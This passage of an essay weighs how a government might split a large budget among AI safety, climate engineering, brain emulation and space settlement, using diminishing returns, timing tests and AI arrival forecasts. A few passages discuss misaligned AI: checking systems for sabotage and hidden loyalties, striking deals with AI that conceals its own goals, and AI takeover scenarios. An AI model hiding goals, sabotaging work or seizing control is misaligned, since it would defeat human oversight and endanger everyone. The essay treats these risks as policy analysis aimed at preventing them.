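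*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) gives practical reasons to doubt that emulation will come first. The best simulation of a whole worm can move but cannot learn. Scanning a human brain would cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with a newer method that swells the tissue so that cheaper microscopes can show the details. The government could afford either from its $300 billion, but researchers would also need to know the rules by which connections between brain cells change over hours and days, and they can't yet observe those changes closely in a living brain.

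Even with help from a superintelligence, the work would take about six months if everything succeeded on the first try, and more likely over a year. The first emulations would also be very different from Hanson's, since one that thought at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips.

Brain emulation is neglected. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. But extra money could do harm if it paid for only part of the work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad, because the results would mostly help people build AI. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that an emulation might be able to suffer.

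*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that most of the value of investing in emulation now lies in an unlikely future in which a worldwide ban gives the technology time to mature. Emulation therefore depends on a long ban almost as much as enhancement does.

### The cost of a long ban

By Bostrom's figures, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 1.5 billion over a 25-year ban. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so many of those people would die because it came too late. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone, including those 1.5 billion. Bostrom's paper also deliberately considers only people already alive. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations would accept a longer delay in return for better odds of survival.

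Background risks would also continue to accumulate. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, suspects that Bostrom's book underestimates these risks. Garrett blamed AI for the apparent absence of other civilisations, but Amodei argues that astronomers could see a superintelligence that had spread across the stars. If something regularly stops civilisations, it is therefore more likely a danger that comes before AI, perhaps one nobody has thought of. Like Garrett's argument, this is weak evidence, because life may be rare.

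A commenter on *Timescales Matter* also raised the problem that computers improve while people wait, so when somebody has the right idea, the resulting AI would start with much more computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares want their ban to cover the computing infrastructure for advanced AI as well. That would help, but governments would have more to inspect.

### What aligned superintelligence can do later

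Forethought makes a case for preparation that doesn't require a long ban. It expects advanced AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions keep working at nearly their usual speed. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

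Forethought asks which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. They can leave a problem to it only if the superintelligence arrives before the problem does and people can still act on its advice. A coup may meet neither condition. A small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country. A later superintelligence might be able to work out how to restore democracy, but the group would control that superintelligence.

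Defences against molecular nanotechnology can mostly wait. Forethought expects nanotechnology to come late in the period of rapid progress, when much better AI could help design the defences. As with drug discovery, that AI would soon surpass any work engineers did today. Forethought would still like a few people to become experts in nanotechnology, in case it affects other problems. Around 2000, by contrast, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both feared that nanotechnology would arrive before superintelligence.

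Rules for claiming resources in space are harder to postpone. Nearly all the energy and raw materials in the solar system are beyond the Earth. The first country to build self-replicating factories in space might become far richer than all the others without using force. Forethought compares this with Russia, which increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still benefits from the land.

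A superintelligence could write excellent rules for sharing these resources, but the leading country might refuse them, just as it might refuse to share the benefits of AI after winning the race. Institutions also take a long time to build. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, which operated under interim agreements for nine years before the permanent ones came into force. Forethought expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.

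A treaty might not restrain a country that had become much stronger than the rest. Forethought replies that if grabbing resources were clearly illegal, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. That is plausible for a slow expansion into space but less so for one that takes months. Forethought also suggests a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, which would give people time to ask a superintelligence for advice before anyone made a permanent claim.

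Forethought would also like a slower transition, but one of its suggestions is that researchers make some advances earlier, which is nearly the opposite of a ban. Fewer advances would then arrive all at once, and the fastest period might be easier to manage. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this to bring the disaster sooner. The suggestion makes sense only if early systems are safe enough to learn from.

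### Forethought's projects for 2026

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) proposes eight projects, listed roughly in order of enthusiasm. The first is an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, including whether they refuse to help someone seize power. The second would prepare AI to do strategic and philosophical research, since getting good advice even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal during rapid change. The third would check AI systems for sabotage and hidden loyalties.

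The fourth project is to make deals with AI systems that may be misaligned. An early system might have goals of its own but be too weak to take over. If it could trust people to reward it, it might admit to those goals and help align its successors. An independent organisation would start by making small deals and keeping them, so that later systems had some reason to trust its promises.

Two more projects would build AI tools to help people reason and cooperate. Such tools might check public figures' predictions against what happened, or verify an arms agreement without revealing either side's secrets.

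Forethought also wants an institute for space governance, which could recommend limits on self-replicating technology and make sure data centres in orbit comply with AI laws. It is much less confident about this project than about the others, because space may become important only late in the transition. But the institute would be cheap, and Forethought thinks even a small budget could achieve a lot, since the space industry apparently spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying.

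The last project is a coalition of AI researchers who would agree to act together, for example by refusing to work for a company that crossed certain red lines. Companies need these researchers now, but will need them much less once AI can do the research itself.

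## The case for funding several projects at once

One person can usually do the most good by concentrating on one thing. Somebody who split their time between alignment, stratospheric aircraft and Mars habitats would be bad at all three. But a society can give different jobs to different people, as Baez pointed out to Yudkowsky, and it has two good reasons to do so. The first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, so a society that spends everything on its favourite project will fund poor ideas in that field while good ideas in others go unfunded. Also, nobody knows when AI will arrive, and a plan that is ideal for one date may be useless for another.

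### Where the next dollar should go

The government with $300 billion should divide its money so that the next dollar would do the same amount of good in every project it funds. If the next dollar would do more good in AI safety than in climate engineering, the government can do more good by moving a dollar from climate engineering to AI safety. As it moves more money, the AI safety ideas left to fund get worse and the climate engineering ideas it has to cut get better, until moving another dollar no longer helps. A project should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

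To set a budget by this rule, the government has to know how quickly returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. Under this law, each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. For example, American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt regards the law as a first approximation, like Moore's law for computer chips, and expects it to fail in very new and very mature fields.

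Suppose that each doubling of spending on AI risk or climate risk removes 5 per cent of the original risk. If we use Ord's 2020 estimates again, 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, a doubling cuts the AI risk by 0.5 percentage points and the climate risk by 0.005 points. The best split then gives AI 100 times as much money, about $297 billion against $3 billion. At that split, doubling the AI programme would reduce risk 100 times as much as doubling the climate programme but would also cost 100 times as much, so the government has no reason to move money in either direction.

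In general, let *r* be the size of a risk, *k* the share of it that each doubling of spending removes, and *x* the money spent on it. The good done by the next dollar is proportional to *rk*/*x*. This is equal across projects when each project's share of the budget is proportional to *rk*, the amount of risk that each doubling removes.

An equal split would be much worse in this example. AI safety would lose about one doubling, raising the total risk by half a percentage point. The climate programme would double more than five times, but this would lower the total risk by less than 0.03 points.

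The answer is very sensitive to the estimates, however:

| Assumption | AI to climate | Climate's part of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's 2020 estimates, equal tractability | 100 to 1 | $3 billion |
| Climate risk is half as large | 200 to 1 | $1.5 billion |
| Climate risk is 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 1 | $30 million |
| AI risk is 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 | $27 billion |
| Each doubling removes ten times as large a share of the climate risk | 10 to 1 | $27 billion |
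| Both of the last two | 1 to 1 | $150 billion |

Ord's views have changed since 2020. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely, but that the risk from nuclear war had risen. His figure for AI is also harder to use than it looks, because, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out, it is unclear how many kinds of AI disaster it covers. Besides an AI that seizes control, Ord worries about people misusing AI and about a slow slide into a future that AI controls. If alignment research can address only half of the 1 in 10 risk, its weight in the formula falls by half.

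Tractability is even more uncertain. Nobody knows whether the next doubling of alignment research would remove 5 per cent of the danger or almost none of it. Natural risks such as asteroids are much smaller but better understood. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord’s policy & research recommendations*, Ord put all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of his figure for climate change, but made ten recommendations about natural risks and eight about climate change. These counts don't show how much to spend on each risk, but they suggest that there can be plenty of useful work to do on a small one.

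The best split also depends on how returns grow with funding. Cotton-Barratt cites research which found that the number of leading contributors to a young field grows with the square root of the total number of contributors, which is faster than a logarithm. If both programmes had square-root returns, the best split would follow the square of *rk*, which would be 10,000 to 1 on Ord's estimates. A Mars refuge would provide nearly all its value only once it became self-sufficient, so the government should pay for either all of it or none of it, apart from cheap research to decide which.

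Another possible reason to spread money is that humanity has to survive every existential risk, not just the largest. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide money among several independent risks, where the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose one chance is 4 per cent and another is 40 per cent. Raising the first to 9 per cent is better than raising the second to 80 per cent, because it more than doubles the overall chance, while the other change only doubles it. So a planner should give more money to risks that people are unlikely to survive, as well as to risks that money can easily reduce.

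The researchers then asked 783 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they gave too little weight to how likely humanity was to survive each one, and on average they spread the money too evenly. A government that funds a bit of everything because it seems fair may also be spreading its money too evenly.

Elga and colleagues assumed that each dollar spent on a risk reduces it by as much as the dollar before. With Ord's estimates, the best choice in their model would be to spend the whole $300 billion on AI, provided the money could cut the AI risk by even a tenth of a percentage point. Humanity's chances of surviving the AI and climate risks, 90 per cent and 99.9 per cent respectively, are so high that multiplying them hardly affects this result. The case for splitting money between AI and climate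 change therefore depends on diminishing returns within each field.

### When each kind of work is worth most

The best split also changes over time. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord described five effects that determine when an hour of work on existential risk is worth most. The main reason to wait is nearsightedness, which means that people see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

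A movement should set its course early, because the longer it heads in the wrong direction, the more effort it wastes. It should also work on self-improvement early. An organisation that learns to manage itself well benefits every year afterwards, just as a student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour much faster, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or collapse.

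Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may also have to be done in order. Ord was least sure about the effect of serial depth, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

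Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on strategy, training and recruitment, and do most of the specialised research after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or persuade other academics to take it seriously. He relied on surveys in which AI experts' median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 to 2050. That decade is now over and most forecasts now give earlier dates, so by Ord's reasoning much more of the AI money should now go to direct work. Nearsightedness is still a good reason to delay detailed plans for a Martian city, but not to delay cutting emissions.

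Even in 2014 there was a good argument for starting some direct work immediately. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) pointed out that many later researchers could prepare for AI that arrived late, but only people already working could prepare for AI that arrived soon. Since returns diminish, each hour spent preparing for early AI would achieve more than an hour spent preparing for late AI.

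He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from a few colleagues. Their median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late case, but that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it. They also expected the late case to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so an extra hour of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as an extra hour on the late case.

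A second calculation assumed that work on a problem attracts more work on it, and that this growth continues until AI arrives. Under those assumptions, work on the late case was about one and a half times as valuable, but colleagues' estimates varied so much that switching from one person's to another's could reverse the result. Neither case was far ahead, and Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for each because a single strategy might suit neither.

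### A portfolio for uncertain dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which argues that people should stop debating whether AI will transform the world soon or late, and plan for both possibilities. His own median date for the transformation is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

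Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against AI arriving early, and that they give this possibility more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that some people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, and so neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or doing foundational research.

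For example, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. If the book was twice as valuable as the next best option before this discount, it is still the better choice. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI. He also accepts that AI safety is likely to be more neglected today than it will be later, which is a reason to favour direct work now.

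If advanced AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035 other companies or another country might lead in AI, and mass unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore wants the portfolio to include some ideas that could not work under present conditions, and fewer that depend on particular politicians or companies. The government could pay for inspections of today's AI systems and also for doctoral students who will not finish until 2031. Either investment could be wasted, but it is unlikely that both would be.

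### Turchin's parallel plans

The portfolio could also be a series of defences, each ready in case the one before it fails. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, borrows this idea from nuclear safety engineering. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, for example through international control of dangerous technology or a friendly AI. Plan B is to survive one, in refuges on Earth or in space. Plan C is to leave records of humanity, perhaps on the Moon, so that a later civilisation might revive people. Plan D consists of ideas that will almost certainly fail, such as asking aliens for help. Turchin separately lists plans that would make things worse, including deliberate depopulation.

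People should prepare all the serious plans at the same time but carry them out one by one. Once a pandemic has begun, it is too late to start digging a bunker. Early preparation can be cheap. Turchin and a colleague worked out eight stages for turning submarines into refuges, costing $1 million to $100 billion and taking 5 to 30 years to prepare. A government could pay for the first stages of several refuges and decide later which ones to expand.

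Turchin roughly estimates that some version of Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe, Plan B a 1 per cent chance, and Plan C less than 0.01 per cent. If Plans A and B succeed or fail independently, having both gives a 10.9 per cent chance. Plan B adds 0.9 percentage points, which could be excellent value if it is cheap. These are one person's guesses, and Turchin warns that probability is hard to apply to events that have never happened.

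He distinguishes this layered defence from Yudkowsky's approach of putting everything into the one plan that seems better than all the others combined. A third strategy is to combine projects that help each other, as Musk's companies do by sharing money and technology.

Plans can also block each other. A ban on advanced technology would prevent space settlement, so Turchin would count that loss against the ban. He thinks most plans are compatible at first, but that versions of Plan A will eventually conflict over who controls the world. A strengthened United Nations and a superintelligence, for example, cannot both have final authority. The government can therefore fund research into both for some years, but it will eventually have to choose between them.

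### What the world spends

Actual spending is far from the 100 to 1 split. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023. To keep to that split, the world would have to spend $190 trillion a year on AI safety, more than the world economy produces.

This comparison doesn't show that climate spending is too high, let alone a hundred times too high. Most of the money buys things such as solar farms and electric railways, which people also want for power and transport, and the spending spares people heat and drought. The comparison does matter to a government that cares only about existential risk. Such a government should count what everyone else already spends, and its next dollar would add very little to $1.9 trillion. It would do better to look for neglected parts of the climate problem.

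Climate engineering research is one such part. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency became one of the field's largest public funders in 2025 by committing about £57 million, roughly what the world spends on other climate action every twenty minutes.

Space settlement has no clear budget of its own. NASA's inspector general expected the Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, to cost $93 billion by 2025. The money paid for rockets and spacecraft that settlers might one day use, but not for a settlement that could survive without Earth.

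Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. That is more than the government has for thirty years. Spending on AI safety is much smaller and harder to count. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have risen a great deal since, but even with around 3,000 people, AI safety is still tiny compared with the AI industry.

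### What a planner would pay

The slang term in that paper's title means the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The two economists asked what share of consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up each year to avoid that outcome. In their low-risk example, AI already makes the world's main decisions. There is a 1 per cent chance that its goals are wrong from the start and everyone dies immediately. If it starts well, there is a 1 per cent chance that nobody can correct its goals when they later prove harmful, and everyone dies after 50 years. Otherwise the economy grows by 5 to 40 per cent a year, depending on the version of the example.

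Growiec and Prettner found that the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the figure is about 25 per cent. They assume that doubling somebody's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. A planner who was more averse to risk would give up almost all consumption, or refuse to build the AI.

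World consumption is more than $50 trillion a year, so 10 per cent is more than $5 trillion. But this is the price of removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. If the payment removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify a little over 1 per cent of consumption in the version with the lowest willingness to pay. The figure is also the most the planner would pay, and the planner should stop sooner if the next dollar would do more good in another project.

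Growiec and Prettner misleadingly present their example as matching the very low estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who is sceptical of these dangers. LeCun's estimate is below 0.01 per cent, but the total risk in the example is about 2 per cent because the example begins after the AI has taken over. Their illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 1 in 200 chance. Allowing for that reduces the lowest answer to about 0.06 per cent of consumption, or a little over $30 billion a year to remove the risk entirely and about $3 billion to remove a tenth of it.

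The world obviously spends too little on AI safety in the view of somebody who thinks an AI takeover would carry a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, because removing a tenth of that risk would be worth more than 10 per cent of consumption in every version of the model. This is not obvious to somebody who agrees with LeCun.

### Whether the resources can move

All these calculations assume that a dollar or a worker can move from one project to another. Money in a government budget can move fairly easily, but most of the $1.9 trillion for climate action cannot. An investor who pays for a solar farm expects to earn money from the electricity, and would not give the same sum to alignment research if the farm fell through. Private investors in rockets and AI chips also want a return. A government can tax these investors or set conditions on what they build, but it cannot directly reassign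 their capital.

Skilled people are harder to move between projects than money. An atmospheric chemist might need years of training to do useful work on alignment, and an alignment researcher would be little help in designing a high-altitude aircraft. Lawyers, forecasters and treaty negotiators can change projects more easily. In his 2014 essay, Ord valued money, political influence and committed supporters partly because they could be applied to whatever turned out to matter most. The government could keep similar flexibility over its thirty years by leaving part of the $300 billion unspent and training some people in skills that several projects need.

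Computing power is unusually easy to move within an AI company. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the AI developer Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research or to customers. Anthropic also warns that some of the equipment it leases could prove poorly suited to its needs.

Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from serving customers or from research that makes AI more capable. In his main example, an AI company starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 45 per cent serving customers and 5 per cent in safety research. If the company could switch its research chips to serving customers as soon as it finished developing the AI, customers would lose a lot from any delay, so it is better to take the power from customers now. If it couldn't,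 some should come from capability research too. Gan also finds that capability research is the better source whenever it uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that it should move computing power from capability research to safety research.

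In that example, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks are assumptions, so the results show only how much a transfer might help. A transfer would be hard to enforce, because inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and some work is both. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence, but it later disbanded the team in charge of that work.

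Some projects compete for physical resources, however much money they have. Data centres need electricity, and so do the electric cars and heat pumps that replace fossil fuels. Machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air use roughly 2 megawatt-hours of energy per tonne, so removing a billion tonnes a year would take about 2,000 terawatt-hours, around 6 per cent of the world's electricity. A government that paid for both AI and carbon removal without building power stations would mostly drive up the price of electricity. Alignment research and small climate experiments need far less power, so they can go ahead together.

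Rockets could become another bottleneck. SpaceX wants to launch equipment for AI as well as settlers and cargo for Mars, and each rocket can carry only one or the other at a time. The conflict is limited because the planets line up for an efficient trip to Mars only about every 26 months. Between those opportunities, the same reusable rockets could launch data centres or satellites, and the income could help pay for the settlement. Cooling the Earth with stratospheric particles would not compete for rockets, since it needs aircraft.

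## Whether the other project can finish before AI arrives

Whether to start a large project now depends on how long it would take, how soon AI arrives and how fast AI could do the same work. Even a fully funded and equipped Mars programme could turn out to be mostly wasted effort, because an aligned AI might arrive partway through and do the rest in a fraction of the time. A programme to cool the Earth might finish so early that AI makes little difference to it.

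### The timing test

Suppose a project would take *D* years if people started now and never had help from advanced AI. Suppose also that an aligned AI arrives after *T* years and could then do the whole project in *d* years. If people wait for the AI, they finish after *T* + *d* years. Starting now finishes the project sooner only if *D* is less than *T* + *d*.

If a project would take people 100 years and AI 20, starting now helps only when AI is more than 80 years away. If AI arrives in 15 years, people who waited will have the result in 35 years, and people who started now will be 15 per cent of the way through when AI takes over the project.

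If the AI can build on all of their work, only 85 per cent of the project remains, which takes the AI 17 years instead of 20. In that case, fifteen years of human effort bring the finish forward by three years. In general the gain is *dT*/*D* years, which is small whenever AI works much faster than people. The gain is zero if the AI uses a completely different method.

The test leaves out several things that matter. Many projects do good before they are complete. Half of a planned emissions cut, for example, prevents roughly half as much warming as the whole cut would. Some of the harm done in the meantime is irreversible, even if an AI finishes the project later. Early work can also produce knowledge that speeds up later work, even if the AI scraps everything people built.

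AI might also never arrive, but people who wait in vain can still begin later, which makes this a weaker reason to start now. If they give up after 15 years, they finish the 100-year project in year 115. With a 10 per cent chance that AI never comes, this possibility delays the project by an average of a year and a half. That delay hardly matters for a garden on Mars, but it matters a great deal for a project that would remove a danger that could kill everyone in the meantime.

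If AI arrives unaligned and kills everyone, the unfinished project is lost no matter when it began. A refuge meant to protect people during AI's arrival must therefore be ready before the AI is, which is a stricter test because it requires *D* to be less than *T* alone.

### How soon AI might arrive

Forecasts of *T* made in late 2026 range from months to more than a century. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away.

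Patel changed his mind largely because AI went in three years from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. He thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because that work consists largely of trying things and checking whether the model gets better, and companies don't need an elegant theory of why a change worked.

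*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI all day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel had himself argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they learn poorly. But his forecast requires only that models first become good at AI research, not at every office job.

Paul Christiano doubted in 2011 that such AI would arrive within a couple of decades, but he now expects it even sooner than Patel does. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026).

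Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the same question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computer chips, fitting ten years of progress into perhaps six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this. His median date for full automation is 2040.

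In July 2026, Ord's median estimate for AI's arrival was still 2038, with an 80 per cent range from about three years to more than a hundred. He could not rule out its arrival in nine months. He is cautious partly because AI keeps mastering the tests people set it, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten.

These dates are for different events. Patel's is for AI that matches every expert, Erdil's is for the automation of all work, and Ord's is for AI that could take over the world and has at least doubled the speed of science. In the test, *T* is the date when an *aligned* AI is ready to remake a planet, and none of these forecasts is for that. If aligning AI takes longer than making it capable, *T* is later than any of these forecasts suggests.

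The need to gain experience could add a further delay. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to learn how a particular company works, and guesses that it might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. For example, an AI that had read everything about Mars would still have no experience of running a factory there.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has some of the best evidence about how fast AI is improving. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the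 current speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Ord's 12-year forecast already allows for some acceleration, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to other tasks. It is therefore too simple to divide the 12 years by the speedup, which would give six years for a doubling and four to nine across METR's range. Erdil still gave 2040 three weeks after METR published its estimate, so it would be a mistake to move his date earlier for the same reason again.

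### How long the projects would take without AI

Stratospheric cooling is the quickest of the large projects. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner concluded in 2018 that no existing aircraft could properly carry the heavy loads it needs to about 20 kilometres, but that a new tanker would be neither very difficult nor very expensive to develop. Their hypothetical programme would begin 15 years later with about 4,000 flights in its first year and add another 4,000 each year, at an average cost of $2.25 billion a year.

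A faster but cruder method would use modified airliners. Alistair Duffey and colleagues found in 2025 that these could release sulphur dioxide at about 13 kilometres, provided they flew at high latitudes, where the stratosphere begins lower down. Twelve million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about 0.6 °C. The method needs roughly three times as much material for the same cooling and cools the tropics less, but it avoids the wait of a decade or so for a new aircraft. *D* is roughly 5 years for this method and 15 for the one using new aircraft, provided governments agree to either.

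Estimates for Mars come mostly from Musk. In 2016 he said a self-sustaining civilisation there would take 20 to 50 launch windows, which occur every 26 months, or 40 to 100 years from the first ship. His later dates have varied. The Chinese columnist 邱 (2026) reports in *先造月球城市，后建火星城市，马斯克的设想能否如愿？* that in February 2026 Musk turned SpaceX's attention to a city on the Moon, which he hoped to build within ten years, and said a Martian city would take more than 20. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so builders there can correct their mistakes much sooner than on Mars.

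By July, Elon Musk was talking about putting people on Mars within five years and thousands of them there within 10 to 12, according to *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. He also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon within a decade, a number he admitted was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

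SpaceX's rocket is a long way behind these plans. Starship has reached orbit but must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026). Musk wanted to send the first cargo to both by the end of 2026. In late October, however, NextLiftoff's *Starship launches* listed only two upcoming flights, another test and a demonstration of the Moon lander in Earth orbit, no earlier than June 2027. A cargo ship that misses the late 2026 launch window for Mars has to wait about two years for the next one.

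The company's nearer-term plans are also commercial. In August 2026 Musk told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon, after SpaceX's launch business lost $542 million in a quarter (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Such factories could teach engineers a lot about building on another world, but neither they nor a few thousand settlers on Mars would make a city that could survive without Earth. Musk's older estimate of 40 to 100 years is still the better figure for *D* because it is for reaching self-sufficiency.

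Warming Mars has started to look easier. *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite and colleagues, 2024) proposes releasing metal rods about 9 micrometres long, slightly smaller than shop-bought glitter. The rods would let sunlight reach the ground but block much of the escaping heat. Per kilogram, they would be more than 5,000 times as effective at warming the planet as the best greenhouse gases. In two climate models, releasing 30 litres of rods a second would warm Mars by about 30 °C or more and start to melt the ice, assuming each rod stayed in the air for ten years.

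Thirty litres a second comes to about 2.5 million tonnes of aluminium a year. Delivering that from Earth would take 25,000 landings a year by rockets carrying 100 tonnes each. The alternative is to mine 20 million cubic metres of Martian soil a year and make the rods there. The rods would need about a thousandth as much metal as the Earth produces, and Ansari and colleagues describe making them as a major manufacturing problem that nobody has solved.

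They are also very unsure how long the particles would stay up. If the particles lasted one year instead of ten, the factories would have to release ten times as many. An October 2026 paper, *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, simulates a Martian year in which nobody replaces the particles that fall, whereas earlier models assumed a fixed layer or constant pumping.

Since the factories need a large industrial base, *D* for warming Mars is roughly the time needed to build a settlement plus ten years. People on a warmer Mars would still need breathing equipment because the air contains hardly any oxygen. The soil also contains toxic salts called perchlorates, and the frozen carbon dioxide at the poles might take centuries to evaporate.

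Erika DeBenedictis, Edwin Kite and colleagues argued in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025 that scientists should start research on terraforming before anyone decides whether to do it. They see warming as the first stage, followed by hardy microbes and then a build-up of oxygen, which is so slow that published estimates for complete terraforming start at about 1,000 years.

### How fast AI could do the physical work

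A small *d* depends on machines that build more machines, because even very clever machines would not help much if they still had to wait for people to pour concrete. As an extreme example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 how long such machines would take to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies.

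In their calculation, machines mine Mercury, turn half of the material into solar collectors, and put these into orbit around the Sun, where they power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight on the collectors becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy lifts material off the planet, and that the material takes five years to become a working collector. The machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

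Without the growing swarm of collectors, the sunlight that falls on Mercury would take more than 300,000 years to supply the energy needed to dismantle it, even with no losses. The total time therefore depends heavily on the length of each cycle and hardly at all on how many machines there are at the start. If each cycle took ten years instead of five, dismantling the planet would take nearly twice as long. The 31 years also begin only once somebody has built machines that can copy themselves on Mercury, which nobody has done yet.

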